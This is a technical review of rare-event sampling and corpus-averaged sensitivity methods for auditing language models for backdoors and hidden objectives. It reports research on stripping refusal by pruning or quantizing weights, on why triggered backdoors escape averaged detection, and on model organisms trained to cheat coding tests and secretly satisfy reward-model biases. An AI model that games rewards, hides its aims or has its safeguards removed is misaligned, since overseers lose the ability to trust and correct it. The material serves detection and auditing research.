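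Engineers often collect failure samples by subset simulation, which replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. It draws a batch of samples, keeps the 10% with the highest output, generates new samples near these with outputs no lower than the lowest one kept, and repeats until the samples fail. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the probability of failure. Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, consider an event with a probability of one in a million. Estimating this probability to within 10% by plain sampling takes 100 million runs. Subset simulation takes seven stages, and in their applications each stage used 500 or 1,000 runs.

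Merritt and colleagues use subset simulation to study a different kind of sensitivity: how much the probability of failure depends on the engineer's assumptions about the inputs. In their first example, the output combines five normally distributed inputs, and the probability of failure is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If all five means are 10% smaller than assumed, this probability triples. The relative uncertainty also grows as they raise the threshold, making failure rarer.

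To find out which assumptions matter most, they vary the means and variances at random, estimate the probability of failure for each setting, fit a polynomial to the results and calculate Sobol indices from its coefficients. Using enough settings mattered more than estimating each probability precisely. With 1,000 settings, 500 samples per stage gave accurate indices, but with 100 settings the indices were wrong even when the probabilities were exact. Fitting the polynomial to the system's output instead would take fewer runs, but such approximations tend to be inaccurate in the tails of the distribution, where the failures occur.

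For a language model, the corresponding assumptions are about what users type. If the same pattern holds, a failure rate measured on one mix of prompts could be several times too low for a slightly different mix.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, avoid choosing an event at all. (Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are.) They limit how fast the probability of any event can change as the input distribution changes, provided that probability is at least e^(−M). Let θ be a parameter of the distribution and W the derivative of the log-density with respect to θ. As θ increases, the logarithm of the event's probability rises at a rate of at most

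min over α > 0 of (H(α) + M) / α, where H(α) = log E[exp(αW)].

A similar formula limits how fast it can fall.

For a standard normal input x with θ as its mean, W equals x, H(α) is α²/2, and the bound is √(2M). Any event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has M = 11.5 and a bound of 4.8, so shifting the mean by 0.01 changes its probability by at most about 5%. The bound is close to the best possible, because the true rate for the event x > 4.26 is about 4.5. The standard Fisher information bound would be 316.

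Unlike the other methods, this one covers events that nobody has thought of. But it applies to assumptions about the inputs, not to directions inside a model. It also cannot reveal that a particular event exists, and it gives no finite limit for an event with zero probability under the assumed distribution, which may be the case for a secret trigger.

### Averaging gradients over failures

Failure samples can also reveal directions. In the running example, with b = 10 and p = 10⁻⁵, the rare direction v has an eigenvalue of only 0.001 over the whole corpus. Over the rare inputs alone, its eigenvalue is b² = 100, far above the leading ordinary eigenvalue of 1.

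Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, use this kind of average. They call the span of its leading eigenvectors the failure-informed subspace. Their gradients are not those of the output f, however. If the system fails when f exceeds c, they replace the indicator with the smooth function

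q = ½[1 + tanh((f − c) / s)],

which rises from 0 to 1 over a range set by s, and average the gradients of log q. The procedure is:

1. Draw samples from the ordinary input distribution, with s so large that every input counts as a partial failure.
2. Reduce s, but not so far that a few samples carry almost all the weight.
3. Weight each sample by q, with a correction if the sample came from a distribution other than the original one.
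4. Compute the gradient of log q at each sample and take the weighted average of the outer products.
5. Keep the leading eigenvectors, as many as it takes for half the sum of the remaining eigenvalues to fall below a chosen tolerance.
6. Fit a normal distribution to the weighted samples along the kept directions, leave the other directions as they were, and draw new samples.
7. Repeat from step 2 until enough samples lie in the true failure region, then use them to estimate the probability of failure.

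The tolerance in step 5 limits the KL divergence between the true distribution of failing inputs and its approximation, so the method drops a direction only if that direction makes little difference among failures.

The method is practical with many inputs because step 6 restricts the fit to a few directions. The number of samples needed to fit a normal distribution to all the inputs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. In a simple linear test with up to 1,000 inputs and failure probabilities down to 10⁻¹⁰, neither the number of inputs nor the rarity of the event affected the method's accuracy.

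The most realistic test was a steel plate with a hole, pulled from one side. It had 869 random inputs, one for the load and 868 for variations in the steel's stiffness. The plate failed if the stress at a point beside the hole exceeded 320 megapascals, and the probability of failure was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. With 100 samples per stage, the method used about 2,400 model runs and 675 gradients, and its estimates had a relative error of 5%. Subset simulation used 16,200 runs and had an error of 22%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million runs to reach 5%.

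On average, three or four directions out of 869 were enough. This number increased as the samples approached the failure region, and Uribe and colleagues suggest that the gradients were revealing new directions where the model was more non-linear. This is good evidence that an average taken far from the failures would have missed some directions. However, the smoothing may explain part of the increase, since reducing s makes the gradients of log q larger and pushes more eigenvalues above a fixed tolerance.

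Because log q levels off once an input is well inside the failure region, its gradients mostly reflect what causes a failure. To find what matters during a failure, a researcher would average the gradients of f itself over the samples from the last stage. This average gives v an eigenvalue of 100.

### Defining the event and reaching it

The eigenvalue reaches 100 only if the sample contains nothing but rare inputs. To collect such a sample, a researcher must define an event that picks out those inputs, which is difficult without knowing the trigger. An auditor of a language model can usually define an event only by the output, such as the model repeating a wrong answer that the user suggested. Ordinary prompts will sometimes produce that output too.

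A loose definition can still help a great deal. Suppose the event always occurs in the rare context, and that when it occurs elsewhere the gradients are like those on ordinary text. The rarer the event is overall, the larger the share of it that comes from the rare context:

| How often the event occurs | Share that comes from the rare context | Eigenvalue of v | Rank of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every input (no selection) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
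| 1 input in 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 | about 50 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | all | 100 | 1 |

An auditor who guesses the right kind of misbehaviour can therefore bring v to the top even if 99% of the selected examples have nothing to do with the trigger. Interpretability researchers select examples even more loosely when they compute importance scores on safety data. If the guess is wrong and the event never occurs in the rare context, v's eigenvalue falls to zero.

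The researcher also needs a way to reach the rare event. Staged sampling works when inputs closer to failure produce higher outputs, because each stage can then build on the last. A two-token trigger chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possibilities. If the right first token raises the output a little, a staged search can find the two tokens one at a time, in at most 100,000 attempts. If that token has no effect on its own, the search may have to try most of the 2.5 billion pairs. The language-switching model described earlier seems to be the second kind, since it responded to a scrambled trigger much as it did to no trigger.

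A hard gate causes the same problem for activations. In the earlier example f(h) = g(h) + 10·ReLU(u·h − 5), the samples with the highest outputs in the early stages are those where g is large, and u·h is no closer to 5 for them than for the rest. Smoothing the indicator removes the jump in the definition of failure but doesn't solve this problem, because the gradient of log q is a multiple of the gradient of f, which is zero along u until the gate opens.

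Sampling would be harder still if one behaviour had several separate triggers. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates from this family of methods become more unstable when the failure region has more than one part. Uribe and colleagues fit a single normal distribution, which matches such a region poorly, and they suggest using a mixture of normal distributions instead.

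The method also assumes continuous inputs with a known distribution, whereas prompts are discrete. A researcher could sample activations instead, but many of the samples might be unrealistic, as with the wide input ranges discussed earlier.

### Dividing the inputs when no event is named

A researcher with no specific event to target can still group similar inputs and average the sensitivity within each group. Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2021), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, form the groups with a clustering algorithm, which avoids cutting every coordinate into intervals. They give each cluster its own active subspace, and the number of directions can vary between clusters.

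By the arithmetic in the table, a cluster does not have to isolate the rare context perfectly. A million inputs would include about ten rare ones. If all ten ended up in one cluster of 50,000, and the other inputs there had ordinary gradients, the eigenvalue of v in that cluster would be 0.02, which would rank v about 50th. In a cluster of 1,000, v would rank first.

But the rare inputs may not fall in the same cluster. Romor and colleagues group inputs by a distance based on the global active subspace, so inputs count as similar if they differ only in ways that hardly affect the output on average. This distance suits building surrogate models but works poorly for finding rare directions, because two inputs that differ only along v would count as nearly identical. A plain geometric distance would avoid this, though in thousands of dimensions ten inputs that differ from the rest along a single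 direction may still not form a group.

Romor and colleagues show that splitting a cluster can increase the actual error, even though it never increases the total of the dropped eigenvalues. Their counterexample is a function that depends only on x₁ except in a narrow strip, where it also has small, rapid oscillations along x₂. If the strip has its own cluster and only one direction is kept, that direction is x₂ because the oscillations are steep, although keeping x₁ would give a smaller error. Local averages, like global ones, can therefore favor directions with large gradients but little effect on the output.

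Bridges, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Active Manifolds*, go further and give up averaging because, they argue, an active subspace can "average out" a parameter's influence. They start at one point and follow the gradient uphill and downhill, tracing a curve from a local minimum to a local maximum. The gradient at each point on the curve shows which inputs matter there. In their experiments, approximations based on this curve were more accurate than those based on active subspaces, but took more computation.

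The curve can show that sensitivity changes along its length, but it passes through only a tiny part of the input space. If the gradient along u is zero everywhere on the curve, the curve never moves along u and never reaches the gate. The algorithm also begins by computing gradients on a uniform grid, which is impossible in thousands of dimensions. Mack and Turner's search with large steps is better suited to language models because it needs no grid and can leave a plateau.

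### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have begun to adapt rare-event methods to language models, so far mainly to estimate probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses the problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given property when inputs are drawn from a given distribution. It covers the simplest case, in which the property is that a particular token gets the highest score as the next token. Simple sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the fraction of sampled inputs that produce the token is almost always zero in both cases.

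*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses staged sampling to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. As in subset simulation, the method sets rising score levels as it runs and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing from one to the next. Such small probabilities matter because so many people use these models. An output with a probability of one in a billion per prompt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion independent prompts.

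The same paper introduces a family of proper scoring rules for comparing estimators of rare-event probabilities, because squared error makes an estimator that always outputs zero look excellent. When the true probability is 10⁻⁵, that estimator's squared error is only 10⁻¹⁰. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

The paper also criticises estimators that rely on whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between activation coordinates. Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on one another, and language-model activations contain extreme outliers that can remain after whitening. In the paper's experiments, the resulting errors were mainly overestimates for rare events.

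When a staged sampler succeeds, it produces examples of inputs that lead to the rare output, along with an estimate of that output's probability. The estimate alone does not identify a direction, but a researcher could average gradients over the examples. As with engineering failures, someone has to specify the output in advance, and the scores have to rise on the way to it. A single token is easy to specify, but "defers to the user when the user is wrong" is harder because checking it requires knowing the right answer to each question.

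Forecasting takes less compute. It fits a curve to the scores in a small ordinary sample and extends the curve to scores outside the sample's range. This can work if the rare behaviour is an extreme case of ordinary variation, but a backdoor need not be. For f = g(x) + 10z, a sample of 1,000 inputs will almost always contain none with the switch on. A normal curve fitted to such a sample puts the chance of an output above 6 at roughly one in a billion. The true chance is one in 100,000, about 10,000 times higher, and the sample contains no evidence that the forecast is wrong.

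## Memorised text, refusal and rare features in corpus-wide measurements

Several studies of real language models have averaged a quantity over a corpus and then checked what happened to structure that the models rarely use. The clearest example involves text a model has memorised word for word.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied loss curvature, which describes how sharply a model's prediction loss rises when its weights change. They measured it with the Fisher information matrix,

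F = E[∇ log p ∇ log pᵀ],

where p is the probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. This is a squared-gradient average like C, but its directions lie in the space of weights instead of activations.

For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles each weight matrix W separately. If a is the activation vector that enters W, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, then

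F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ].

The eigenvalues of this product are λᵢμⱼ for every pair of eigenvalues, one from each matrix. Each λᵢμⱼ corresponds to a component of W that reads from one activation direction and writes to one output direction.

Earlier research found that the loss is unusually sharp around individual memorised examples. Averaged over a corpus, however, the directions used by memorised passages are flatter than shared directions, because each memorised passage is sharp in its own direction. For example, if one memorised passage in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses, that direction's average curvature is 0.01. This is 100 times less than the average for a shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage.

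The average for these sharp directions is small because the other passages contribute nothing to it. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel, but squared gradients cannot cancel.

K-FAC lowers the estimated curvature of rare components a second time. Suppose a component's activation and gradient directions are active on only a fraction p of tokens, with magnitudes α and β there. Its true average curvature is pα²β². K-FAC multiplies two separate averages, pα² and pβ², which gives p²α²β². If p is 10⁻⁵, the estimate is 100,000 times too low.

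### Editing out the flat directions

To test whether memorised text depends on the flat components, Merullo and colleagues removed them from OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and compute the two averages for each matrix to be edited.
2. Rewrite each matrix as a sum of components, one for every pair of eigenvectors.
3. Sort the components by λᵢμⱼ and keep the largest until they account for 60% of the total.
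4. Set the rest to zero.

They applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. For comparison, they used Balanced Subnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to remove. One test used passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. Another used famous quotations, which Balanced Subnet had not been trained on.

| | Original model | K-FAC edit | Balanced Subnet |
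|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

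The edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, but reasoning from information in the prompt mostly survived. On one problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Rarer facts suffered more. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city barely changed. (The frequency ranking is approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.)

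Results from a simpler edit weaken the case for using curvature in particular. This edit used no text and ranked components by the singular values of the weight matrix. Afterwards, 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations survived, and perplexity was 22.5. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of the quotations survived, compared with 40% after the simpler edit. It also did better in an image classifier trained with some random labels. With either method, the share of random labels that the classifier reproduced fell from 82% to 3.5%, but only K-FAC substantially improved accuracy on new images, from 67% to 72%.

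Discarding the low end of an averaged spectrum as noise can therefore damage abilities that matter on particular inputs. Perplexity rose by only a fifth, while recitation almost disappeared and the mathematics score fell by a third.

Finding one of those abilities at the bottom of the spectrum is harder. Each matrix has millions of components, and Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing on passages they already knew the model had memorised. They also warn that the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable. Their experiment gives an auditor a reason to look there, but the auditor would still need a way to tell a backdoor from thousands of obscure facts.

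### Keeping the examples separate

One way to avoid this dilution is to compute a Fisher matrix F(x) for each example x and look for patterns before averaging. For a small change δ in the model's weights, ½δᵀF(x)δ approximates how far the model's predictions on x will move. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) approximates each example's matrix as a sum of simple matrices from a shared list, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. Each matrix on the list can therefore represent a part of the model that several examples depend on.

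The list of matrices is much shorter than the set of examples. For one set of 133,838 trivia questions, it had 2,048 matrices. The fitting procedure minimises the total error over all the questions, so a pattern that only one question uses is unlikely to be included.

Matena and Raffel also rescale every example's matrix to the same size. They explain that otherwise a few examples with very large matrices would dominate, and these examples are usually atypical. Rescaling is reasonable for describing common strategies, but an auditor may want to look at the atypical examples first.

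Curvature at a single example is not always a reliable sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in image generators, the curvature at a training image does not reflect how many copies of that image were in the training set. The study measured curvature with respect to the image, not the weights, so it does not contradict the OLMo results.

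### Weights that matter for refusal

Importance scores rank individual weights, usually so that engineers can remove the least important ones. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used them to look for the weights behind refusal, a chat model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. One of their scores, SNIP, is

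I(w) = E|w · ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the loss on a given response. The quantity inside the bars is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight w were zero. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents cancellation, as in the Morris score μ*.

Wei and colleagues computed the scores for Llama2-7B-chat on two sets of text. The safety set contained harmful requests with refusals, and the general set contained ordinary instructions with anything related to safety filtered out. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, but also cut average accuracy on six standard tasks from 58% to about 35%. Many of those weights evidently matter for ordinary language tasks too.

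They then removed only the weights that scored high on the safety set but not on the general set. After searching over the cut-offs, they found groups containing less than 3% of the weights whose removal raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on the standard tasks stayed above 50%.

A second version used directions, which makes it easier to compare with an active subspace. For each weight matrix, Wei and colleagues found the directions that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on each set of text. They took the six leading safety directions, projected out the 96 leading general ones, and removed what was left from the model. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, while its accuracy remained at 58%. The removed parts were therefore essential to refusal on those requests, but keeping only the 96 leading general directions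 would have discarded them.

The method was designed to find directions outside the general ones, so it cannot show that refusal lies mainly outside them. Removing only the most important safety direction, without the projection, lowered accuracy to 38%, which suggests that refusal also depends heavily on shared structure.

The weights it finds are also not the only ones that control refusal. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, almost half of the model's total, and trained the rest on 50 harmless examples. The model still complied with 91% of harmful requests, the same rate as when no weights were frozen.

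Later work has instead removed weights that contribute to harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed them in repeated small steps, cutting the rate of unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3% in Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8% to 3.8% in Mistral-Small. In a smaller model, removing 3% of the weights in one pass reduced the usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. Importance scores estimate the effect of removing one weight from the original model, so they may become inaccurate when many weights are removed at once.

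### Does the calibration text decide what compression destroys?

Pruning removes weights to make a model smaller, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. Many methods first run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data, to see which weights matter. Wanda, a common pruning score, multiplies a weight's absolute value by the overall size of the activations that feed into it on this sample. If the sample contains no harmful requests, weights that matter only for refusal could score low and be among the first removed.

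Some experiments fit this explanation. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest importance on safety text, the model kept most of its accuracy and became slightly harder to misuse. Removing the same share of weights at random made it less accurate and less safe. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing safety text, because neither version used scores from general text.

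*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tests a method that identifies circuits important for alignment and protects them from pruning. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat accepted 21.6% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 35.3% under the same amount of ordinary pruning. Protecting these circuits reduced the damage, but much of it remained.

The text used to repair a pruned model seems to matter as well. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family, but only 29% to 51% after whole layers were removed. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Further training on a mix that included safety examples restored this behaviour. Another recipe, which chose its training text differently and used no safety examples, left the model refusing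 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The recipes also differed in other ways, so the missing safety examples may not explain the whole difference.

But compression methods that use no calibration text, and so average nothing over it, can also weaken refusal. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that rounding a model's weights to a standard 4-bit format, without retraining, made it write a phishing template it had previously refused to write. Removing the 10% or 20% of weights with the smallest values also destabilised refusal.

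Loss of refusal after compression is therefore weak evidence that a corpus average failed to capture it. A convincing test would change only the calibration text and keep the model, compression method and amount of compression the same.

### Dictionaries and the text that trains them

Training the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder involves no averaging of gradients, but it does minimise an average error over a corpus. A common version minimises

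E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ],

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of dictionary entry i, and λ sets the penalty for using entries.

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s, perpendicular to everything else, to the activation on a fraction p of inputs. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average squared error by ps². This has the same form as the eigenvalue pb² of a rare direction, with the activation size s in place of the slope b. The penalty reduces the benefit of including the feature to p(s − λ/2)², or to zero if s is below λ/2. When the dictionary has limited room, including common features with large activations therefore brings the most benefit.

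Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much the corpus matters for refusal. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the same layer of a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a broad collection of largely web text, and the other on the same number of tokens from chatbot conversations. The researchers then tried to rebuild a known refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

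A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary. Removing that entry's direction from the model's activations suppressed refusal slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest entry in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent harm in general and often activated on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary trained on it would gain little from a separate entry for harmful instructions.

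The standard quality measures barely reflected this. On chat data, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile dictionary explained 75%. Having a clean feature for refusal makes little difference to an average over all activations.

The experiment used one small model and one training run per dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights could share just 30% of their features. Kissane and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data represented refusal better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

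Their target may also be only part of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, although pushing activations along any of them has a similar effect.

### Making room for rare features

A larger dictionary may still miss rare features, because the extra entries could go to describing common features more finely. Some features occupy a curved set of points instead of a single direction, and an autoencoder can keep reducing its error by covering that set with more entries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with points on a circle, which an autoencoder can divide among 4, 8 or 24 entries.

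Changing the corpus is often more efficient. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on medical text learned more specific and interpretable medical features than general-purpose dictionaries did. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on their chosen subject, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and continue training an existing autoencoder on the retrieved text. In their physics experiment, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text.

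They tested this on a classifier that had learned to use gender to tell professors from nurses. They tried to find and remove the dictionary entries that represent gender. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose to 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Retraining the classifier after the removal eliminated most of this advantage, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. The advantage was much larger when they shrank the dictionaries to an eighth of their size. Even after retraining, accuracy was then only 57.1% with the general dictionaries, compared with 88.5% with the specialised ones.

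Muhamed and colleagues also replaced the average loss with a tilted loss,

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)],

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i in a batch of N. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it is close to the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 63 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. In an ordinary average, the rare example has 1/64 of the weight, or 1.6%. With t = 1, it has 99%. In a small test model, this reduced the error on rare tokens while slightly increasing the average error.

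The tilted loss does not require labels for the rare examples, but they must be in the batch and the autoencoder must reconstruct them badly. An example with a rare, weakly active feature might be in the batch but not be reconstructed badly, while unusual formatting or corrupted text might meet both conditions.

Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features slowly, even when the dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging multiplies the update for an isolated feature by its frequency. Under plain gradient descent, a feature present on one input in 100,000 would take 10,000 times as long to learn as one present on one input in ten. The paper corrects for this by dividing the update by the estimated frequency, using a different Fisher matrix from the one in the memorisation study.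 In theory, when the estimate matches the frequency in the batch, the autoencoder learns common and rare features at the same rate.

In a synthetic test with 16,384 known features, the method detected the rarest quarter better than the alternatives did. After training on about 6 million tokens, it also matched public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which were trained on 8 billion, on one measure of concept detection. This second result does not isolate rare concepts, and the method also changes how the autoencoder decides which features are present.

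Training for longer on the same text also doesn't affect every measure of quality equally. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well with much less data than researchers usually use, but need more to learn the same features reliably. Good average reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned a stable set of features, and whether that set includes rare features is a separate question.

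### Where the comparison with gradients breaks down

Dictionaries and squared-gradient averages both weight a rare direction in proportion to its frequency, but dictionaries count how often the direction is active, while gradient averages depend on how often the output is sensitive to it. Kissane and colleagues' result therefore does not show that a gradient average over the Pile would miss refusal. The model's output might be sensitive to the refusal direction even on text that rarely activates it, as in the earlier gate example.

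Olmo and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of information. Their autoencoder can use only a fixed number of entries at a time, and it chooses them by the score

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · ∇L|),

where zᵢ is the strength of entry i before the selection, dᵢ is its direction and ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss. In GPT-2 small, adding one of the resulting directions to the activations raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as directions from a comparable autoencoder without gradients.

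This improves the dictionary for features that are both active and influential, but it does not help on either side of a closed gate. Before the gate, the direction's gradient is zero, so it gets no boost. After the gate, zᵢ should be close to zero, which no gradient can make up for.

Unlike C, a dictionary can give a rare feature its own entry even if that feature overlaps with common ones, because it can contain many more entries than the activation space has dimensions and they need not be perpendicular. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular, so they can mix such features together. However, a second training run may produce a dictionary without the rare feature, whereas C is the same every time a researcher computes it from the same gradients.

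## Finding backdoors and hidden objectives without the trigger

Ordinary prompts can expose a hidden objective even when the model's answers to them look normal. Two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provide the strongest evidence. In each, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw.

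### Hidden objectives in the Jacobian lens

One organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its makers first trained it on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat, then rewarded it for success in coding exercises. It learned to cheat on many of them and began to misbehave in other ways too. Safety training then corrected its behaviour in conversation but not when it worked on coding tasks as an agent.

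Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare the model after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. At the start of each response, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens in the middle layers.

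One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The top words included "code", "request" and "prompt" in the baseline, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the other three versions. The same difference appeared across the 40 prompts, and the baseline produced almost none of the listed words. The signal was strongest when the researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, and weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself.

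On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal in any version, so an auditor who tested the model only in conversation would have missed it.

The words were already common after the model trained on the documents, before it was rewarded for anything, so part of the signal may come from reading about cheating and not from a tendency to cheat. The rewards then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which suggests that it also changes with the model's behaviour. A model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but discourage them would be a more informative control than the clean baseline.

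The makers of the other organism trained it to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have particular biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues gave it neutral prompts (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on one of the biases (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about itself. They recorded whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the response.

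The two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias applied. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the misaligned model at the same positions.

So a map averaged over ordinary text revealed a hidden aim while the model was reading an arithmetic question. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice "reward" in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

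### Traces of finetuning on unrelated text

Other experiments show that narrow finetuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can affect a model's activations on almost any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of general text through a model before and after finetuning. They averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write.

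The researchers tested 33 finetuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, others on bad medical or financial advice, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Depending on the model and the type of finetuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the finetuning. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of the model that preferred cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

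They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the finetuning had been for. With five prompts to try on the two models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the finetuned models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every finetuning example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the finetuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions of general text in two.

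Mixing general text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. One general example for every ten finetuning examples reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of general and finetuning examples, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the general subject. The mixture also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

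The method needs the original model for comparison, and none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger.

### Why a triggered behaviour may leave less behind

The average difference in activations is a signed average, so it dilutes rare behaviours just as the Jacobian lens does. Suppose finetuning adds a vector of length 1 to the activations whenever the new behaviour is active. The average difference has length 1 if the behaviour is always active, but 0.00001 if its trigger occurs in one text in 100,000.

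Suppose also that unrelated differences between the two models vary from text to text, with a standard deviation of 1 along the same direction. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces this noise to about 0.01. The permanent behaviour is then clearly visible in the average, but the triggered one is too small to distinguish from the noise.

A backdoor could still be visible if it leaked slightly into ordinary text. At 5% of its full strength, the vector would have an average length of 0.05, five times the noise. Training can produce such a leak. Suppose 10% of the finetuning examples contain the trigger and are paired with a fixed reply. Until the model can recognise the trigger, it predicts best by giving that reply a 10% probability on every input. Once it can, the other 90% of the examples reduce the leak but may not eliminate it.

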